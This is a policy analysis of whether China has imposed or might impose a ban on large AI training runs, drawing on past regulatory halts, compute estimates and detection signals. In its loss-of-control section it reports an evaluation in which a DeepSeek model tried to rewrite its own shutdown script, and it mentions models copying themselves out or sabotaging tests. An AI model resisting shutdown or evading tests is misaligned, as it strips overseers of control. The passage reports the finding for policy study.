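In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited this but carried no serious penalties. Within days the science ministry ordered He's team to stop, but a second pregnancy was already under way, and a third edited child was born in 2019. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, since no law specifically banned creating gene-edited babies.

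A year later, the NPC Standing Committee amended the Criminal Law to make it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The amendment took effect on 1 March 2021. Serious cases carry up to three years in prison, and especially serious ones up to seven. Scientists have not reported a birth from such an embryo in China since then, but a clinic that broke the law would be unlikely to disclose one.

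Within days, the state ordered one team to stop, but it took 27 months to bring a criminal ban into force. The ban makes it a crime to implant edited human embryos, but laboratories may still edit them for research, within limits. A similar law for AI would let developers train very large models but punish them for releasing one without permission.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Trigger | Time to act | Legal form | Length | Result |
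|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Fukushima accident | 5 days | Published State Council decision | 19 months | Stricter standards, slower growth |
| Games, 2018 | Agency reshuffle, worries about children | Unclear | No published order | About 9 months | Far fewer new games |
| Games, 2021–22 | Campaign against gaming addiction | Unclear | No published order | Over 8 months | Small studios closed |
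| Crypto mining | Financial risk, energy use | About a month | Committee statement, local orders, then national notice | Still in force | Mining shrank and partly went underground |
| Edited embryos | Birth of edited twins | Days for one team, 27 months for the law | Ministry order, then criminal law | Still in force | No known births since the 2021 law |
| Nvidia chips | Self-reliance, distrust of Washington | Weeks | Mostly window guidance | Since August 2025, partly eased | Small, controlled imports |

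China has lifted its halts on industries it wanted to keep, but not its bans on activities it did not want. Nuclear power was a national priority, and approvals resumed after 19 months. Video games were a large business that the Party distrusted but did not want to destroy, and both halts lasted less than a year. Officials saw little value in cryptocurrency mining or gene-edited babies, so they had no reason to lift those bans. With so few cases, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it makes sense. Large AI models are much more like nuclear power, because the government wants them, so a halt to training would more likely be a pause while officials wrote safety rules than a permanent ban.

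Nuclear power is probably the best overall comparison. A foreign accident led the State Council to pause a favoured industry within a week, even though nothing had gone wrong in China. AI differs in two important ways. Every nuclear plant already needed the government's approval, so the State Council only had to stop giving it. No Chinese regulator currently approves training runs in advance, so officials would have to create a permit or use a related one, such as those for data centres and energy. Delaying power stations also did not let another country get ahead in anything that Beijing greatly feared losing, whereas delaying AI would.

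Mining is more useful for judging enforcement. Large clusters, like large mines, use a lot of electricity and depend on local governments for power and land. Provinces that had welcomed miners acted against them within weeks once Beijing made clear it wanted mining stopped, which suggests that local reluctance would not protect large AI clusters for long. However, mining had few supporters in Beijing, while the owners of the largest AI clusters include Alibaba and Huawei, which could argue their case to senior officials before anyone cut off the power.

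The Nvidia curbs are the best guide to an unofficial ban, because officials would make the same kind of call to a handful of the same companies. Those companies had partial substitutes for the H200, however, and could tell shareholders that they were buying Chinese chips. A developer that had to stop training larger models would have no substitute for its main product, so it would resist more strongly and its staff would have more reason to talk to reporters.

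### Cases in which China did not halt anything

All of these cases were found by looking for halts, so estimating the chance of a training ban from them alone would give too high a figure. Many scares did not lead to a halt. In August 2015 explosions at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin killed 165 people and left 8 missing. The government inspected other sites and moved some factories away from cities, but it did not halt the chemical industry. In March 2025 three students died when a Xiaomi electric car crashed shortly after its driver-assistance system had been steering. The industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems could do and tightened control of software updates, but it did not take the systems off the road. The NDRC responded publicly to the AI incidents of 2026 by calling for international cooperation.

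The collection also omits any halt that stayed secret. Outsiders know about the games freezes because listed companies lost money, and about the Nvidia curbs because an American company reported its sales. If officials had quietly told a single laboratory to abandon a project and it had complied, public records might contain no trace of it.

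## How would outsiders know that a ban was in effect?

Outsiders would learn of a published ban on the day Beijing issued it. They would have to infer an unpublished ban from the behaviour of Chinese developers, and the most obvious clue, an absence of very large training runs, is weak. No Chinese developer appears to have publicly reported a run of 10^26 FLOP, but either an unpublished ban or a shortage of good chips would explain that.

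### The largest known Chinese runs

The training run for DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, remains one of the best-documented large Chinese runs. Newer models are bigger, but their developers have often published less about them. Alibaba said in September 2025 that it had trained Qwen3-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. It did not give the number of active parameters, so anyone estimating the training compute has to guess that number.

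| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40–100 billion (assumed) | 36 trillion | 0.9–2.2 × 10^25 |
| A 2026 Chinese model with over 2 trillion parameters | 60–120 billion (assumed) | 40–60 trillion (assumed) | 1.4–4.3 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (American) | Not published | Not published | About 5 × 10^26 |

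Reinforcement learning after the main phase of training might double the Chinese totals, which would bring the highest to nearly 9 × 10^25 FLOP. So the training of Chinese models released by early December 2026 probably never took more than 10^26 FLOP, but one model may have come close. The uncertainty is greatest for ByteDance, which keeps its best models' weights private and has an unusually large amount of computing power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of China's completed data-centre capacity.

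The figure for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used in AI. Epoch lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 150 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3's. The gap may now be wider. Epoch finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest American run of late 2026 would be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

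If China's largest runs grew at the same pace from 3 × 10^25, they would pass 10^26 in about nine months. Seeing no such runs in 2028 would therefore be more surprising than seeing none now.

### How long would 10^26 FLOP take?

The time depends on how many chips a developer links together, how fast they are, and how much of their rated speed the training software manages to use. Suppose a company has 50,000 chips, each rated at 8 × 10^14 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C. If it uses 35% of that speed, the cluster performs

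50,000 × (8 × 10^14) × 0.35 = 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second,

and needs about 7.1 million seconds, or 83 days, to reach 10^26. With 10,000 chips the same run would take 413 days.

A 413-day run is possible but makes little sense, because a rival who started when it ended could match the result with less than a third of the compute if the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months. Epoch AI found that longer runs had contributed about a third of scaling since 2018, and suggested that developers who could not lengthen runs further might add chips or spread the work over several clusters.

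Chinese companies now appear to have clusters of the necessary size. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with a trillion parameters, on 50,000 Chinese chips. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* calls it the first model of that size trained entirely on such a cluster, and says reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu had already done the same are false. But the size of a cluster doesn't reveal how much compute a training run used. If LongCat-2.0 had 50 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, the run would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about a week on those chips at 35% utilization.

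Satellite images point to larger sites. The table below gives chip counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. Its figures are based on the assumption that every chip at a site works on one run at 35% of its rated speed. The estimates for the two sites in Inner Mongolia come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

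| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 | 41 days |
| VNET, Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 27 days |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | About 1.1 million | 3 days |

By this estimate, China has had a site large enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP since about November 2025, so outsiders have had only a year to look for such a run.

The owners may also have had good reasons not to try. They may be using the chips at these sites to answer users' questions. The chips may also work badly together on a single job, and at 20% utilization the 50,000-chip run would take 145 days instead of 83. Epoch AI guessed from Chinese AI companies' job advertisements that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to serve users but rarely to pre-train large models. Practitioners at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 described Huawei's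 chips as about two generations behind the best foreign ones, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

Developers also use much of their compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. A company with 50,000 chips can perform about 4.4 × 10^26 operations in a year at 35% use. If it divided that compute as OpenAI did, its final runs would total about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, less than half of one run at the threshold. Chinese developers may divide their compute differently, but a company can own enough chips for such a run and still have good reason not to do one.

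### Chip supply at home

China as a whole has plenty of computing power for a large training run, but developers lack enough fast, well-connected chips under one company's control. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would use about 37,000 of them, or 1.3%.

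China's production of AI chips is growing but remains far below Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. The chip shortage may therefore last for years, and during that time it will be hard to distinguish from an unofficial ban.

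Smuggling makes a ban harder to detect. Companies with smuggled chips have good reason to keep quiet about them, so some large runs may be missing from the public record. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, but the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Training abroad and the American rule

Many Chinese developers get round the shortage by renting chips in other countries. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary, cites research by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, finding that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute. It reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in data centres across South-East Asia. In September, Everlyn and her co-writers expected Chinese companies to double their leased overseas capacity between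 2026 and 2029, to nearly four gigawatts.

A new American rule made this far less certain on 19 November 2026. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule is meant to stop the use of data centres in third countries to avoid existing limits on chips (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there.

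The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Those chips would need about 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so any foreign cluster that could do a very large run for a Chinese customer is far above the limit. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between linked data centres, because the rule counts their combined performance.

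Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Fortune commentary also points out that the rule controls the supply of chips, not the rental of computing power, and relies on what the supplier knows about the data centre's customers. Some Chinese developers will probably keep their access for a while.

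The US rule makes a Chinese ban harder to detect. If Chinese companies announce fewer large models in 2027, the rule will be the most likely cause. A ban by Beijing would be a better explanation if the slowdown also affected companies that had never rented chips abroad and had enough at home. Timing could also help, since a slowdown that began before November 2026 could not be a result of the rule itself, though developers may have expected something like it.

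### Which signals would be strongest?

The table lists nine possible signs of a ban, roughly from the strongest to the weakest. All of them can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A published rule | It covers exports, release or one use of AI | Read the Chinese text to see whether it stops training, and above what size |
| Company filings and listing documents | Lawyers list every risk they can think of | Compare the wording with last year's and with competitors' |
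| Cancelled or smaller clusters | Local overbuilding, or too few chips or tenants | See whether sites for serving users go ahead while training sites stop |
| Several companies stop just below one figure | Similar budgets, or a wish to avoid export licences | See whether companies with no foreign business stop there too |
| Late flagship models | Failed runs, missing chips or disappointing results | See whether competitors with different chips are late at the same time |
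| Technical reports omit compute | Trade secrets, or smuggled chips | See whether several companies drop the same figures within a few months |
| Staff accounts | Rumour, or confusion with the curbs on Nvidia chips | Find people at competing companies who give the same date and limit |
| Fewer procurement notices | Private purchases, or a switch to renting | Look at suppliers' sales and customs records |
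| Power use and satellite images | Chips serving users instead of training | Look for the same change at several sites |

**Filings** rank high because a listed company can be punished for misleading its investors. MiniMax and Zhipu both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch used their disclosures to study how much they spent on final training runs. In October, MiniMax reported an export registration to the stock exchange within a week. An order to stop training larger models would matter far more to shareholders, so the filings would probably contain some trace of it, perhaps a vague reference to "regulatory requirements" or an unexplained fall in research spending.

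ByteDance, Huawei and DeepSeek are not listed on a stock exchange, which leaves a gap in this evidence. Disclosures by the companies that rent them data centres could partly fill it. VNET and GDS, two Chinese data-centre companies listed in the United States, signed orders for 1.3 gigawatts of capacity in the first half of 2026. But Everlyn and her co-writers calculate that these two won barely a third of the orders from ByteDance and Alibaba since 2024, so ByteDance could cancel many orders elsewhere without either company noticing.

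**Cancelled clusters** would be easy to mistake for a sign of a ban. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, reported in May that projects already operating in Inner Mongolia accounted for only about 7.5% of the investment planned there. The central government has repeatedly warned local officials not to build too many low-quality data centres. If half of those plans were cancelled, the region would still expand its computing power several times over, and the cancellations would mostly be evidence of bad planning. It would be more suspicious if officials stopped a half-built site that had a major developer as its tenant, chips on order and fast links between its buildings.

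A **shared ceiling** on training compute would suggest a ban, but outsiders might not be able to see it. If five companies announced models trained with 8.8, 9.1, 9.3, 9.6 and 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the same year, and none above 10^26, budgets alone would be unlikely to explain the pattern. However, when developers withhold the number of active parameters, compute estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and a cluster of runs just under 10^26 would look like a scatter from 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The export threshold that MOFCOM proposed in October also gives companies a commercial reason to stay below 10^26.

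**Late models** would be a slow sign of a training ban, because laboratories could go on releasing finished models for months. A developer might finish a run in March and release the model in June, so an order issued in April would not affect releases until the autumn or later. Gradient Flow suggested in July that the way laboratories shipped their next models would be the earliest real sign of new export controls, which seems right for a limit on release but not for a ban on training.

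**Staff accounts** deserve more weight than their place in the table suggests when several people tell the same story. Outsiders learned of the Nvidia curbs mostly from such accounts. Details of training also leak. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that went into unusual detail about the company's computing infrastructure, training and views of Huawei's systems. If officials had told DeepSeek to keep its training runs under a fixed size, it might have come up in remarks like these.

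A denial from a laboratory is less useful as evidence. At the July conference, heads of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society's visitors that the government had not pressed them to stop publishing their models, although MOFCOM's talks about export restrictions had already begun. The laboratory heads may have been telling the truth, since the government can consider a restriction without pressing laboratories to change what they do, but they may also have had reason to be discreet with foreigners.

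**Procurement records** mainly cover universities and state bodies, which have to publish tenders, while private companies can buy without doing so. Customs data sometimes reveal purchases that buyers would prefer to hide. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a mismatch that Epoch considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. If demand for training hardware collapsed in both official and smuggled channels, a ban would become more plausible, but a good new Chinese chip could also explain the drop.

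### What satellites can and cannot see

Outsiders can estimate how much power an AI data center can use by viewing its cooling equipment from above, because AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) identifies the cooling units on each roof and estimates that they could remove 286 megawatts of heat from four buildings. It excludes another group of nearly identical buildings because they had far fewer cooling towers and probably held ordinary servers.

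They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear around moving objects because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Three buildings passed these tests, and the fourth seemed complete but idle. Cottier and Bye estimated from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation, that the three held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

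The estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 93 days at the bottom of that range and 24 days at the top, so the site is big enough for such a run at either end.

Satellite images are much worse at showing what the chips are doing. A site that trains one enormous model and a site that answers millions of questions both run their cooling fans hard. Electricity readings from each site would help tell them apart, because thousands of chips training together tend to speed up and pause in step, while the load from users rises and falls with the time of day. Chinese grid companies do not publish those readings. Satellite images could therefore reveal a ban that emptied buildings or stopped construction, but not one that made a company switch its chips from training to serving customers.

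Coverage is also incomplete. In September, Epoch AI's data-centre project covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites (*AI data centers*). Everlyn and her colleagues found that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, partly because the biggest tenant and several of the largest landlords publish no accounts.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how much a clue should change one's mind. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

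Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance that China has an unofficial ban at 10^26 FLOP. A year then passes without any known Chinese run of that size. The analyst thinks this had a 95% chance of happening under a ban, allowing for some disobedience, and a 70% chance without one, because chips are scarce and companies are secretive. The new probability of a ban is

(0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.70) ≈ 0.067,

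or about 7%. A whole year of missing runs has barely changed the answer.

Suppose instead that staff at three competing companies independently describe the same order, and the analyst judges this 20 times as likely under a ban as without one. The probability then rises from 5% to about 51%. With both pieces of evidence, it would rise to about 59%, provided they are independent.

Signs of a ban are often not independent of each other. A late flagship model, a missing technical report and a year without large training runs may all have the same cause, such as a computing cluster that arrived six months late. An analyst who treated them as three independent pieces of evidence could wrongly conclude that a ban was in effect.

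The absence of leaks is evidence against a ban. The press reported the Nvidia curbs within weeks, and a training ban would upset more people. If an unofficial ban had only a 20% chance of staying out of the news for a year, and there were a 95% chance of no credible report without a ban, a year of silence would reduce a 5% probability of a ban to about 1%. The 20% is the most debatable of these figures, and should be higher for an order that reached only two or three executives and lower for one that cancelled projects employing hundreds of engineers.

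### Was a ban in effect in December 2026?

Almost certainly not, at least at 10^26 FLOP or below for China's main commercial developers.

No published rule banned large training runs, since the October draft that AsiaOne described concerned only exports and overseas deployment. Company accounts are also evidence against a ban. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and all three spent more cash than they brought in. Much of that investment could be for serving users, but companies don't usually spend this way when they expect officials to stop their main projects.

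Construction has also continued. Wu (2026), in *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition*, reported that it was speeding up in November. At Bayin Ulanqab, which VNET describes as suited to training, a ninth building had all its chillers by May. Epoch expects the site to reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, which would be enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under nine days. At Horinger, the local government announced in September that another building had completed its acceptance filing. The largest American sites are still much bigger. Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic has a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts (Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026)), compared with 221 at Bayin Ulanqab.

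*Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language news by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, includes reports that Beijing plans to invest 2 trillion yuan (about $300 billion) in national AI computing infrastructure and that government investors joined DeepSeek's 50 billion yuan funding round. A government could fund computing power and still cap individual training runs, but it would be odd to put public money into DeepSeek while secretly forbidding it to build a bigger model.

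Behavioural signs of a ban are weak or absent. Estimates of training compute for Chinese models are spread widely below 10^26 operations, with no cluster around any one figure. Meituan advertised its 50,000-chip cluster, though it could have said less. No credible account from staff or officials appears to describe a limit on training-run size, even though reporters spent much of the year asking Chinese AI companies about chips and export rules.

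The only observation that fits a ban is the lack of a confirmed Chinese training run above 10^26 FLOP, and scarce chips explain that well enough. A probability of about 1% that a ban is in effect seems reasonable, and a figure above 3% would be hard to defend.

That estimate does not cover a ban with a much higher threshold. No Chinese company seems close to a training run of 10^27 FLOP. If officials had quietly told the main developers never to exceed that size, nobody would have had to cancel a cluster, delay a model or change a technical report, so outsiders would learn of the ban only through a leak.

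## Why might Beijing want to limit training, and why might it refuse?

Chinese leaders have many worries about AI, but only the fear of losing control of it gives them a strong reason to limit the size of training runs. They could address most of their other worries better by controlling how people use models, who can obtain them or where companies build data centres. Beijing's reasons to refuse a limit are mainly economic and strategic, and it has spent far more on those goals than on the concerns that favour a limit.

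### Fear of losing control

A model could in principle do harm before anyone releases it, for example by copying itself out of the laboratory or sabotaging the tests meant to catch it. Rules on release would come too late to prevent this, so a government worried about it would have reason to control training itself.

Senior officials do talk about the danger. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. The safety framework of September 2026 treats loss of control as a core risk. On 8 December 2026 a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, called for timely improvements to measures against loss of control but did not say yes or no, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？外交部回应* (2026).

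The spending is less impressive. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a coalition of existing institutions rather than a large new laboratory. Beijing does not appear to have announced a budget for research on controlling AI close to the 2 trillion yuan it reportedly plans to invest in computing.

Some of the best Chinese evidence on the danger comes from a test that DeepSeek commissioned. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, evaluated a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and published the results on 25 November. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's safety filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This falls far short of escaping human control, but it is the kind of behaviour that worries people who want a limit.

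But the result is not a clear argument for capping the size of training runs. DeepSeek probably trained that model with less than 10^26 FLOP, so a cap at that level would have allowed it. The filters also cut the rate by more than two-thirds, which an official could take as a reason to require filters. Such a rule would not help with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without them. A cap makes most sense to someone who thinks much larger models will be much harder to control and that tests will not give enough warning.

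### Cyberattacks and weapons

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six AI risks in the CAC's journal in September 2026. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen warned that some countries could now find software flaws quickly and in bulk, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at risk.

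Limiting Chinese training runs would do nothing about American models. A security minister who fears those models would want Chinese ones that can find the same flaws first, so this worry is partly a reason to train bigger models. Martin summarizes the other risks on Chen's list as threats to political security, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and monopolies, the use of algorithms in governing society, and military AI. The list has no separate entry for a model escaping its developer's control.

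A cap would be more useful against criminals or terrorists who misuse a Chinese model, because a weaker model would help them less. But a cap based on total compute would miss some dangerous models. A specialised biology model can need far less compute than a general chatbot. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the American executive order of 2023 therefore set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. Testing for dangerous skills, removing hazardous material from training data and restricting access address misuse more directly.

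### Party rule and social order

Chen's first warning was that AI threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security. According to Cowhig's translation blog, the ministry worries about networks of AI accounts that mass-produce persuasive, varied posts that appear human.

A ban on training large models would do little to stop propaganda, because smaller models that are already free to download can produce it in bulk. Writing a 500-token post with a model of 30 billion active parameters takes about 2 × (30 × 10^9) × 500 = 3 × 10^13 operations. Even at a tenth of the speed DeepSeek achieved per chip in training, a single chip could write almost 100,000 such posts a day. China's existing controls on filing, labels and social media accounts are much better suited to the problem.

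The Party might also fear a private company that owned an extraordinarily capable model. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start, then made the company restructure. With AI, Beijing could keep the model and tighten its control over the owner through licences, Party committees or state shareholdings. Government investors have already joined DeepSeek's latest funding round.

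### Jobs, electricity and scarce chips

Officials have acknowledged that AI could put people out of work, and the NDRC discussed its effects on employment in November. But jobs depend mostly on how widely employers use AI, and the central government wants them to use much more of it. The State Council is targeting more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials who wanted to protect jobs would probably use labour law. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker simply because AI had taken over the job.

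Beijing has even less reason to cap training to save electricity. China uses more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, so a run of 10^26 FLOP, at 114 million kilowatt-hours, would use as much as the whole country does in about six minutes. The strain on a local grid could be serious, but the way to address that is with rules about where data centers are built.

Scarce chips are a better reason for Beijing to intervene, though not to impose a general cap. Ten developers with 10,000 chips each would each need most of a year for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but one developer with all 100,000 chips could finish it in weeks. A planner who wanted China to have the best model would therefore stop most companies from doing large runs so that one or two could do larger ones.

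The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) already moves towards central coordination. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, the plan's call for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure gives the central government more say over where capacity goes. The plan also encourages companies to use large public clouds. If planners later steered scarce chips to favoured companies, the effect on small developers would be like a ban, though the largest runs could still go ahead.

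### Why Beijing might refuse

**Rivalry with the United States** is the strongest reason to refuse. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should seize the opportunity and win the advantage in AI. Chen, whose ministry has more reason than most to stress danger, called AI the main arena of global technological competition and said innovation should be the driving force and security the baseline.

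A cap would also put China at a disadvantage if the United States kept training larger models. On current trends, the largest American run of late 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, 50 times a cap of 10^26. With fivefold growth a year, the largest run would be 250 times the cap by late 2027. Better algorithms and distillation would make up some of the difference, but probably not for long.

Chinese officials are suspicious of foreigners who ask them to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing for a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. The foreign ministry called this kind of talk fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what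 safety cooperation was supposed to look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing power. Beijing would find it awkward to adopt a limit at home that looked like the one Washington was trying to impose.

**AI Plus**, the national programme to spread AI through the economy, is a weaker reason to refuse limits on training than it first appears. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation, and few of these uses need a record-breaking training run. Xinhua reports, in a review of AI news from November, that 34 newly selected model factories had developed more than 1,000 industrial agents and were using over 300 million tokens a day. If the agents ran on a model with 40 billion active parameters, this would take about 2.4 × 10^19 operations a day, which roughly eight chips could handle at the speed assumed above.

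Xinhua also describes competition between developers as shifting from the number of parameters to efficiency and cost. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, for example, cost about 60% less per task than its predecessor in one set of tests. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would not impede this kind of progress for several years. The cap would become a disadvantage if factories and hospitals wanted agents that only larger models could power, or if foreign competitors had those agents first.

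**Local governments** have money and reputations at stake in computing centres. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a network of centres in Wuhan whose total capacity was projected to reach 30 exaflops (3 × 10^19 operations a second) in 2025. At 35% of its rated speed, the network could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 110 days if all of it worked on one job, which is almost certainly impossible because the capacity is spread over several sites. Many other cities have made similar investments. Under a cap on training, local officials could fill the machines with other work, so they would have more reason to resist a limit on building computing centres.

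**Open-weight models** have given China influence it would not want to lose. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a US congressional committee in April that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Developers choose these models largely because they are cheap and good enough, so a cap on training would not drive them away immediately. But Chinese models would become less attractive if American companies released much better open ones.

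**Chip shortages** already keep Chinese training runs small. Few if any Chinese developers could exceed 10^26 FLOP soon, so a cap at that level would do them little harm today, but it would also achieve little. The harm will grow as chip supply improves. Chan reports that Chinese chips had 41% of the domestic market in 2025 and that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Beijing has spent many years and vast sums trying to free its companies from a foreign limit on computing power, and officials would need a very good reason to replace it with one of their own.

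### Who in China argues for what

The Chinese figures closest to supporting a ban are senior scientists. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has signed several statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the government on AI governance, have done the same. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they called on governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Registration would give officials the information they needed to stop a run, though it would not stop one by itself.

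Yao and Zhang went further in October 2025, when they signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Like the Sanders–Casar bill in the United States, the statement sets no compute threshold.

These are prominent figures. Xi wrote to Yao personally in 2024 to praise his work in education and research. But their influence on this question is unclear, since no official plan or draft published since then has adopted the prohibition they asked for.

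In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, released the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sorts models into three zones according to test results. Developers can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring, but need stronger safeguards in the yellow zone. In the red zone, they should suspend deployment, development or both. The laboratory tested leading models that summer and placed all of them in the green and yellow zones.

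This is probably the clearest provision for stopping development in any Chinese safety document, but it is voluntary and depends on a model's capabilities, not its size.

Most officials who speak about AI stress development and usually present safety as a condition for it. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for quickly setting up a system to prevent and control risks, to keep AI's development "healthy and orderly". This phrase is compatible with much stricter supervision, but officials have used similar ones about industries they were heavily subsidising.

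Others doubt that the extreme risks deserve much attention. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, has argued that failing to develop AI would be the greatest insecurity. Zhu Songchun, who runs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that today's large language models lead to general intelligence and favours systems that learn from much less data. People who agree with Zhu have little reason to fear a very large training run, but they also have less reason to fund one.

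### What companies have promised

Chinese developers have made safety promises for some time, but have said less than American companies about how they carry them out. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, promised to test their models for serious dangers and to be more open about them, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary from January 2025. They did not set a point at which they would stop training.

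Zhipu had made a stronger formal commitment. In May 2024 it joined American and other companies at a summit in Seoul in signing commitments that included a promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an agreed level. The signatories were supposed to publish those levels by February 2025, but Zhipu did not.

This reticence may be partly political. DigiTimes cites a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for extreme risks without publishing the results. Experts told the newspaper that the authorities' caution about AI led companies to be discreet, to avoid damaging confidence in the market.

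DeepSeek became much more transparent on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight models and the best models available only through controlled services. The table follows the account in 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

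| Tier | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Normal safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the frontier | Analysis against red lines, mitigations, tests without filters, ethics committee approval |
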